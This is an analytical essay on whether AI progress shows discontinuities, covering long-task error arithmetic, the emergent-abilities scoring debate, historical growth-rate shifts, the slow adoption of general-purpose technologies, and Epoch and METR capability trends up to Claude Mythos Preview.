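Grace left open whether this pattern is common. Four of the ten large robust jumps on her list were in speed across the Atlantic, a measure that counts a technology only if it can cross the whole ocean. The two telegraph cables fit the pattern as well as the flight and the missile do. Telegraphs already worked on land, but a cable couldn't carry messages across the Atlantic until it reached the other side.

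### Long tasks

A long task can set a similar minimum for an AI system. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If the system gets each step right with probability p, it finishes the task with probability p⁵⁰. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of steps at which half of all attempts succeed, log(0.5) ÷ log(p).

| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Length of job finished half the time |
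|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% looks like a modest gain on a test of single steps, but for a job with 50 independent steps that must all succeed, it multiplies the overall success rate by more than a hundred.

The curve is steep but continuous, and the break comes from what the user requires. If the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year, success on the 50-step job rises over five years from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86%. A company that needs four successes in five cannot use the system in year four but can adopt it in year five. Whatever the length of the job, going from 10% to 90% success takes about four and a half halvings of the error rate. The arithmetic of long tasks alone therefore produces a quick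 transition rather than an overnight one, and its speed depends on how fast errors are falling.

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that useful work may need success rates of 80%, 99% or even 99.9999%. The best model he discussed, from early 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person 59 minutes with 50% success, but only 15-minute tasks with 80% success. The length of tasks that models could complete was then doubling about every seven months, so a user who needed 80% success had to wait about 14 months longer for a model that could handle tasks of the same length.

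Those figures come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and they show that the simple formula is slightly wrong. If the risk of failure per step were constant, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it was between a quarter and a sixth. A system may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or some tasks may be harder than others of the same length, which would produce the same curve. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot distinguish between these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. For five leading models in METR's first data release, the repeated runs are evidence against a constant or falling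 risk. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns the best of the ordinary models tested this way had made a mistake in more than half its attempts. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later. This happened even with larger models, but not with models that reason in writing before they answer. One such model, DeepSeek's R1, carried out more than 100 steps in a single turn, while the version without written reasoning failed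 at four. A change of method can therefore move a system past a minimum much faster than the gradual trend would.

Checking has a similar effect. If a system gets 90% of its steps right, then finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it ends up with 99% right. Its success rate on the 50-step job rises from 0.5% to 60%, even though its first attempts are no better than before.

Even the strongest models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench*, published in October 2026, tests how well models write code for working three-dimensional scenes. Scores fell as the chain of events grew longer. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored only about a fifth of what it did on short chains. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool.

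### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), when scores rose sharply. On another test, of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its design was the problem, but a much larger Google model of the same general design later succeeded.

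Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only when every digit of a sum is correct, the score is roughly the per-digit accuracy raised to the number of digits, the same calculation as for long tasks. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reports results for three-digit addition that show how much this can explain. The last column assumes three-digit answers and independent errors.

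| Parameters | Whole answer correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Between the first two models, the score for whole answers rose by about six percentage points for each doubling in size. Between the last two, it rose by about nineteen. Accuracy per digit rose by about nineteen points per doubling over the first interval and thirteen over the last, so the skill was improving more slowly just as the whole-answer score began to rise faster. The rise looked even more abrupt because there was no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

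Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways. When they rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of symbols that needed correcting, the sharp rise became gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the small models had been doing slightly better than chance. In a large collection of published results, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also made an image program with steadily shrinking errors appear to improve suddenly, by counting an image as correct only if its error was below a cutoff.

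Their rescoring also has a weakness. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. A score that treats this answer as nearly right changes smoothly with the model's output but doesn't measure whether the model can add.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Changing the score does not remove every jump, but some of the examples used to show this are poor. Berti and colleagues include French-to-English translation, where scores rose suddenly on BLEU, a measure that gives partial credit. But BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so a translation with no matching run of four scores zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is itself a sharp measure.

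Experiments with many copies of the same model give better evidence. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. On an addition task, the models split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. As models grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually, so someone who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or gradual improvement, depending on luck. No model succeeded below a certain size, and the successful group appeared abruptly once models passed it. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

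In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of up to 410 million parameters through training and recorded the probability each gave to the correct next word or symbol, a measure with no pass mark. For a task such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability stayed near zero for thousands of training steps and then jumped between two saved copies of the model. At the same point, the model learned which earlier parts of the text to draw on. When the researchers transplanted those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence that the jump came from a change in the model and not from the scoring. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, but the timing varied at random.

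The best evidence against sudden jumps covers far more models. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that pooled results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This finding can be reconciled with the training experiments. If each model acquires a skill suddenly but at a different point, the average over thousands of models will rise smoothly, and so will scores on a benchmark that mixes hundreds of skills.

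The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect a change inside the model. The jumps best supported by evidence are in narrow skills, and researchers have mostly shown them in models far smaller than current commercial ones, because training hundreds of large models would cost too much. These jumps give little reason to expect a sudden rise in general ability.

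### When only the finished task counts

A jump produced by the scoring rule is not a jump in the model's underlying skill, but it can reflect a real jump in the model's effects, because some tasks are all-or-nothing. An aircraft that can fly only 90% of the way across the Atlantic fails to cross it, whatever metric is used. Much the same is true of a mathematical proof with a false step, or of a break-in that stops at the last locked door. Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny this. They wrote that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and that they knew of no studies on whether human judgement itself has thresholds.

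For other work, partial credit is a more accurate measure. A translator can use a draft that is 90% right. People can also reorganise a job so that each mistake wastes less work. Suppose someone checks the 50-step job after every ten steps and has the system redo any batch that contains an error. At 90% accuracy per step, a batch succeeds 35% of the time, and the whole job takes an average of about 143 steps. Without the checks, the system would need an average of about 194 attempts at the full job, or 9,700 steps. The checks almost remove the threshold, provided that somebody can recognise a bad batch and that checking takes little effort. The aviators who crossed in hops in 1919 also split up their task, but their stops took so long that a ship was faster.

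So the same gradual improvement may have a sudden effect in one occupation and a gradual effect in another. Forecasting which will happen requires knowing how long the tasks are, what success rate users require, how easily they can check unfinished work, and how fast the models are improving. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises anyone who sees an apparent jump to try a continuous score and to look for internal measures that moved first. These measurements are also useful before a jump, because a test that counts only finished tasks gives very little warning. If a system gets 90% of its steps right, a hundred attempts at the 50-step job will produce no successes about 60% of the time. A test of a hundred single steps would show about ten errors, and if a later model made only five, the improvement would already be visible.

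## Changes in the rate of growth and the slow adoption of new technology

A technology can also depart from its past trend through a lasting rise in its growth rate, which eventually produces more progress than a one-off jump. How long that takes depends on the size of the jump and on the old and new growth rates.

Suppose two metrics start equal and both double every T years. One jumps by J doublings and then resumes its old pace, while the other starts to double every t years. The faster-growing metric takes the lead after J ÷ (1/t − 1/T) years. If its doubling time falls from 20 years to 5, a metric that jumped by three doublings stays ahead for 20 years.

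### When a jump starts a faster trend

Grace looked for discontinuities and sharp changes in the rate of progress in AI Impacts' 38 trends. Fifteen trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. If the link is real, anyone who sees a discontinuity should expect more fast progress soon afterwards. Grace called the link a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

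Superconductors are an example of how closely a discontinuity and a change in the rate of growth can be connected. Until 1986 the record temperature rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. It then went from 35 kelvin in 1986 to 93 in 1987, which AI Impacts counts as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. From 1986 onwards the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate.

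At the new rate, an ordinary year brings nearly 14 years of progress at the old rate, which is enough to count as a discontinuity even if no single material stands out. Part of Grace's link is therefore arithmetic, and some of her 14 coincidences may be a single event described in two ways. The superconductor burst also faded. The record passed 130 kelvin within seven years, rising by an average of more than 13 kelvin a year. Since the overall average at the new rate is only 5.7 kelvin a year, later progress must have been slower than that.

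Light intensity is a better example of a lasting change. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The doubling time fell from about 140 years to 13 months. The growth rate of land speed records also changed very distinctly, but the records came so close together that none was far ahead of the long-run average.

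Printing sped up the growth of book production for centuries. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* estimates that output in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before Johannes Gutenberg's press of about 1439, and every 43 years afterwards. Over three centuries, the old rate would have multiplied production by about seven, while the new one multiplied it by about 126. The figures for handwritten books depend on many rough corrections, and the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, so they can't show how abruptly the change began.

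The causes of growth changed too. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, the historians who compiled the data, found that the numbers of monasteries and universities and the size of towns explained almost 60% of the variation in medieval book production per person. After printing, cheap books made learning to read more worthwhile, and more readers allowed larger print runs, which made books cheaper still.

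Language models may be starting another change in the same market. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* counts 6.7 million new releases in 2023–25, up from 3.6 million in 2020–22. Two periods are not enough to distinguish a one-off rise from a new growth rate. The gain to readers, an estimated 5% or so, was much smaller than the gain in titles because many of the new books were poor.

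### Three speeds of world growth

Hanson applied this idea to the whole economy in a 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He described the history of world output as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady doubling time. In the rounded figures he used later, they are:

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
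| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 280 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

By this account, the change from farming to industry was a far bigger break than any one-time jump. The atomic bomb raised explosive energy per kilogram by about eleven doublings. If a farming economy had grown by eleven doublings overnight and then returned to its old growth rate, an industrial economy starting from the farming economy's original size would have overtaken it in about 170 years.

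Another transition of similar size would make world output double every three weeks to three months. Hanson regarded the history as only weak evidence that this would happen, and two earlier transitions are very little to extrapolate from. They are also a poor guide to what would cause the next one. Someone who had seen only the move from hunting to farming could have guessed that growth might speed up again, but not that coal and machinery would cause it.

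The economist Michael Kremer had proposed a rival account in 1993, in which growth accelerates along a single curve because larger populations produce more ideas. In a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argued that the data cannot support this account. Estimates of population and output thousands of years ago are largely guesswork, so a close fit to them is little evidence for the curve. Garfinkel was mainly criticizing the single-curve account, but Hanson's doubling times for hunting and farming come from the same kind of data.

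This criticism does not undermine the contrast between farming and industry, which hardly depends on ancient statistics. An economy that doubled every 15 years for a thousand years would grow by a factor of about a hundred billion billion. Every medieval economy was too large to have grown that much since, so growth must have been far slower for most of history. The data are too poor to show whether the growth rate changed in steps or along a curve.

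### The slow start of the Industrial Revolution

Better data exist for Britain, and they have made the Industrial Revolution look less sudden. In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described a "take-off" that lasted about twenty years, from 1783 to 1802. Two years later Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts cut the figure to about 0.5%. He and Knick Harley, who had independently lowered the estimates of industrial growth, defended the new view that growth had accelerated slowly over a long period.

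Much of the difference came from the older estimates giving cotton too much weight. Cotton output was growing very fast, but cotton was a small industry in the eighteenth century. Suppose cotton grows by 7% a year and everything else by 1%. If cotton makes up 5% of the economy, total growth is 1.3%. If a statistician mistakenly gives cotton a 20% share, total growth comes out at 2.2%, and the economy seems to have taken off.

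The revision affects how much change people at the time could have noticed. Over thirty years, growth of 1.6% raises output per person by 61%, while growth of 0.5% raises it by 16%. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages hide how radically some regions and trades had changed. Both descriptions can be true, since spinning in Lancashire could change radically with little effect on the national figures.

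A slow start can still lead to a new era if the fast-growing part of the economy becomes a larger share of the whole. In the following example, one sector grows by 6% a year and the rest by 0.5%, and neither rate changes.

| Years later | Fast sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 7% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 23% | 1.7% |
| 75 | 53% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 4.9% |

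After a century this economy grows eight times as fast as it did at the start, although no single year marks its takeoff. The table assumes that the fast sector's products keep their value. If their prices fall as quickly as their output rises, people keep spending only 2% of their income on them, and growth measured by what people spend stays at 0.6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect falling value to restrain AI in much the same way. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that machines can't yet do. *AGI is not a milestone* adds that the weakest sector will hold back long-term growth. This restraint depends on people still having valuable work to move to. If AI could do nearly all the tasks in nearly every sector, the slow sector would shrink to very little and the restraint would mostly disappear.

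### Forty years from the power station to the factory floor

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it makes further inventions worthwhile in the industries that adopt it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these features in 1995. Adoption is slow in large part because people have to make the further inventions separately for each industry.

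The standard example of slow adoption is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920.

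Factories at the time drew their power from one large steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft connected by belts to every machine. Buildings were tall and cramped because machines had to stand near a shaft, and the whole system turned even when only one machine was working. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they saved little.

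The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But a company whose old factory still worked well had good reason to wait until the factory wore out. Firms also had to learn how to run the new layout. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it gave workers more autonomy and required different hiring and training. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

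### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will follow the same path, and they begin by separating methods, applications and adoption. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan also divides adoption in two, since individuals can start making simple apps with AI long before software as a whole adapts to the technology. Each stage can move at its own speed, so rapid progress in methods doesn't imply rapid effects on the economy.

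Daniel Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster supports the separation. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of what AI would be like up to 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls his technical predictions eerily accurate but reports that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and fellow forecaster Eli Lifland, reply that general AI largely removes the need for separate applications. A lawyer can consult a chatbot much as she would a paralegal, without waiting for a software company to build a legal product. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for some work, such as translation. Their counterexample was a social network's recommendation system, which runs on general AI methods but still needs around a million lines of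 hand-written code. That example has weakened since 2025, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their other point holds up better. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, so a model can't learn it from records.

#### Safety and the boldest users

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. In an earlier review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour for decisions such as criminal sentencing and child protection, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals learned the danger of newer methods from a tool that the software company Epic made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis,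 so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Driverless cars are another main example of slow adoption. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve through practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because companies could not safely let cars that drove badly practise on a million public roads at once.

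Alexander and his co-authors answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long delay reflects how much data current AI needs rather than a fixed limit. They also think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters, because the boldest users set the pace. They cite surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Doctors could use ChatGPT on their phones without waiting for a hospital committee to approve it.

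Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such totals mix trivial and serious uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures probably differ because different doctors were asked different questions. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed a treatment.

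Both sides are partly right about medicine. A doctor can start using a chatbot today, but a hospital that lets software diagnose without a doctor needs regulators, insurers and courts to accept it. AI can therefore enter the consulting room as quickly as the most willing users adopt it, but it can replace people there only as quickly as those institutions allow.

#### Counting users, hours and money

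Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people and organisations take years to change their habits, even when no safety rule stops them. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely. It was used in between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours and was estimated to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those ranges imply that people produced about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after their first mass-market release, but they cost far more to try than a free website.

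Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it took about another year to reach 200 million, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. ChatGPT's "thinking" models reason at length before answering. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose these models on a given day, almost a year after the first one came out.

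Alexander and his co-authors question whether hours are the right measure. They note that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon transformed shopping. They suggest looking at what people are willing to pay, and the figures for 2026 are striking on that measure. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by October and OpenAI about $40 billion. Together, that is about $105 billion, or roughly a thousandth of world output.

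Whether $105 billion looks large depends on whether one considers the level or the growth rate. Epoch AI found that the leading AI companies' revenue had grown more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, or more than threefold a year. If revenue kept tripling each year from its October level, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in a little over four years. Growth that fast has to slow eventually, but it would have to slow soon for AI's effects to take decades.

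Prices are falling even faster. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell by 47% a quarter over three years, or about thirteenfold a year. He also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and cites an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a leading model at once. Working nonstop, these copies would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Adoption depends on whether anyone would have enough work for them, which is an open question.

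Thompson observed in May 2026 that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, had rising pay and employment. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it also fits the view that AI will transform the economy later in the decade, because something growing very fast has little visible effect while it is still small.

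#### Whether faster methods would change anything

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these limits that AI's economic effects will be gradual even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast. The trading firm Citadel Securities, quoted in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), likewise argues that even if AI systems can improve themselves, their use by businesses won't necessarily compound in the same way. Gathering the knowledge that AI would need also causes some delays. A new drug, for example, requires trials on people, and better or cheaper models don't shorten the time patients take to recover.

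The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous, but only in the way the face of Mount Everest is: "But you still wouldn't want to ski down it." It expects AI to soon do much of AI research and become able to overcome the other obstacles itself, by designing robots, planning new factories or helping officials cut red tape. People needed the forty years after Edison's power stations to work out what to do with electric motors, which could not help them do so. A sufficiently capable AI might do much of that work for its users.

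The electricity comparison is most likely to fail on this point. AI could plausibly shorten the search for a better way to run a factory or a law firm, but it would do less to shorten delays caused by conflicting interests. American air traffic control, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. They maintain that changes to an AI's technical design cannot remove external limits of this kind, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

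Slow adoption of AI would not make its eventual effects small. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. The writer questions how such a technology can be called normal. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as electricity did, and electricity eventually changed nearly every kind of work.

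### The buyer who needs nobody else

The atomic bomb faced almost none of the delays that usually slow the adoption of new technology. It had one buyer, the American government, which already had aircraft and crews to deliver it. Using it did not require industries to reorganise or the public to learn new habits. The United States used the bomb three weeks after its first test, whereas factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity.

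An AI application resembles the bomb in this respect if one organisation can decide to use it, already has the means to act on the results, and doesn't need cooperation from the people affected. Most of the economy doesn't meet these conditions. A company that designs a drug with AI still needs the cooperation of patients and regulators, and a school with an excellent AI tutor still needs pupils to do the exercises.

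In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. Breaking into computer networks is a clear example. Their argument that society can cope with misuse therefore rests on the balance between attackers and defenders. Slow adoption can tip that balance towards attackers, because one attacker needs only one working tool, while thousands of hospitals and water companies must each install their own defences. Thompson accepts their case about jobs but not about these risks. This is consistent, because the effect on jobs depends on employers adopting AI, while an attack requires only the attacker to adopt it.

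Financial trading is an intermediate case. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading by a small number of firms probably played a part. Their software could affect the whole market without being widely adopted. Regulators then introduced new limits on trading, including automatic halts, so the effect came quickly but did not last.

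The AI Futures Project bases most of its case on three adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies fit the comparison with the bomb best because they are skilled users of their own models, face little regulation of their internal use, and can apply a better model to their research on the day it is ready. Governments fit less well. Alexander and his co-authors cite a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, but an official who drafts a policy with AI in an afternoon may still need a legislature to pass it.

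The speed of adoption is hardest to judge in the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and follows its own dynamics, so their argument for slow effects doesn't cover the field the nuclear comparison comes from. The AI Futures Project points to $800 million in US Defense Department contracts signed with four AI companies in 2025. That is about a thousandth of the department's annual budget, and a contract is only the start of adoption. An army that wants AI to plan its supply lines has to retrain staff and connect old databases, much as a large company would, but an intelligence agency may need only the model and a small team to break into a foreign network.

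## Whether AI progress has left its earlier trend

AI's abilities may already have broken from their earlier trend, even if AI is spreading slowly through the economy. Most attempts to test this use the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, both of which have risen faster since 2024. However, no single model has come close to what AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity, a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Such a jump would be almost impossible on trends that already rise this fast.

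### How the two scales work

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in its index. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumes that the expected score depends on the gap between them:

- Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test. Epoch estimates each slope together with the capabilities and difficulties.

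*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that capability rose in a straight line over time. The method did not force this result, because the calculation does not use release dates. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. If real benchmarks follow curves of different shapes, equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability.

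METR's scale uses a more familiar unit, time. METR records how long people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a similar S-shaped curve to the models' success against the logarithm of the human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. Epoch AI found that five points on its index corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Steady progress therefore appears as a straight line on a graph of the index and as an exponential curve on a graph of the time horizon.

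Converting a jump into years of earlier progress removes the arbitrary units, but the result still depends heavily on the curve chosen for that progress. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is an example. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about one hour. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reproduces METR's later chart, which shows four hours for Mythos Preview and a few seconds for the models of early 2020. If the horizon grows by a constant percentage, those figures put Mythos Preview about a year ahead of the long-run trend. If it grows along a straight line, the first hour took six years, so the next three hours represent eighteen years of progress, and Mythos Preview was a discontinuity. AI Impacts would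 choose the constant percentage, because the record clearly follows it.

### The faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves by how well each predicted the capabilities of models released after the period it was fitted to. It used this test because many curves can fit the same past data.

| Curve | Formula, with t as time | Implied pace of progress |
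|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Two lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and the rest | a possible jump, then a new constant pace |
| Bent line | straight, with at most one bend | changes once at most |
| Logarithmic | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | keeps rising |
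| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

They applied these curves to four metrics: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. For each metric, they fitted every curve to a small early set of models, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. They also dropped observations to see whether the winning curve depended on one or two models. Frequent releases can look like fast progress, so they prepared the data in four ways. In one, they drew a line between successive records and counted every day equally. The broad conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

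Progress had sped up on three of the metrics. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so by this account AI has had both a jump and a change in growth rate. For any single metric, though, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The forecasts differ greatly, since the two lines would continue at today's pace while the hyperbola would reach infinity on a definite date.

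WeirdML showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. Only about a year of the WeirdML results came from before reasoning models, so the analysis could also have missed a break in the trend. The three metrics that sped up focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer automatically. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

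The cause is also uncertain, partly because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning within the same few months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% increase in the pace of its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. It dated a 40% increase in the pace of METR's horizon to October 2024. Both estimates rest on few record-setting models, so either date could be off by several months. An index is also skewed towards whatever its newest and hardest tests measure, and reasoning models are good at mathematics and code.

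The record among Epoch's scores rose by about seven points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to o1-mini in September 2024. The full version of o1 added nearly six points that December, or about ten months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the three months that had passed, which puts o1 roughly seven months ahead of the trend.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its own version of the Epoch index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the system card (the safety and testing report) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to the scores of those after it. The second line was 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep as the first, depending on the date chosen.

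That range is wide because it depends on very few models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the line after the break covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the higher ratio would have been about a third lower. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and warned that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower its score.

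Mythos Preview's distance above the earlier trend is easier to interpret. Anthropic's system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

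| Model and measure | Ahead of the earlier trend | In years | Share of a ten-year discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index | 5.8 points, about 5 months | 0.43 | 4% |
| Mythos Preview, Epoch's cyber index | 7 months (3 to 13) | 0.58 (0.25 to 1.1) | 6% |
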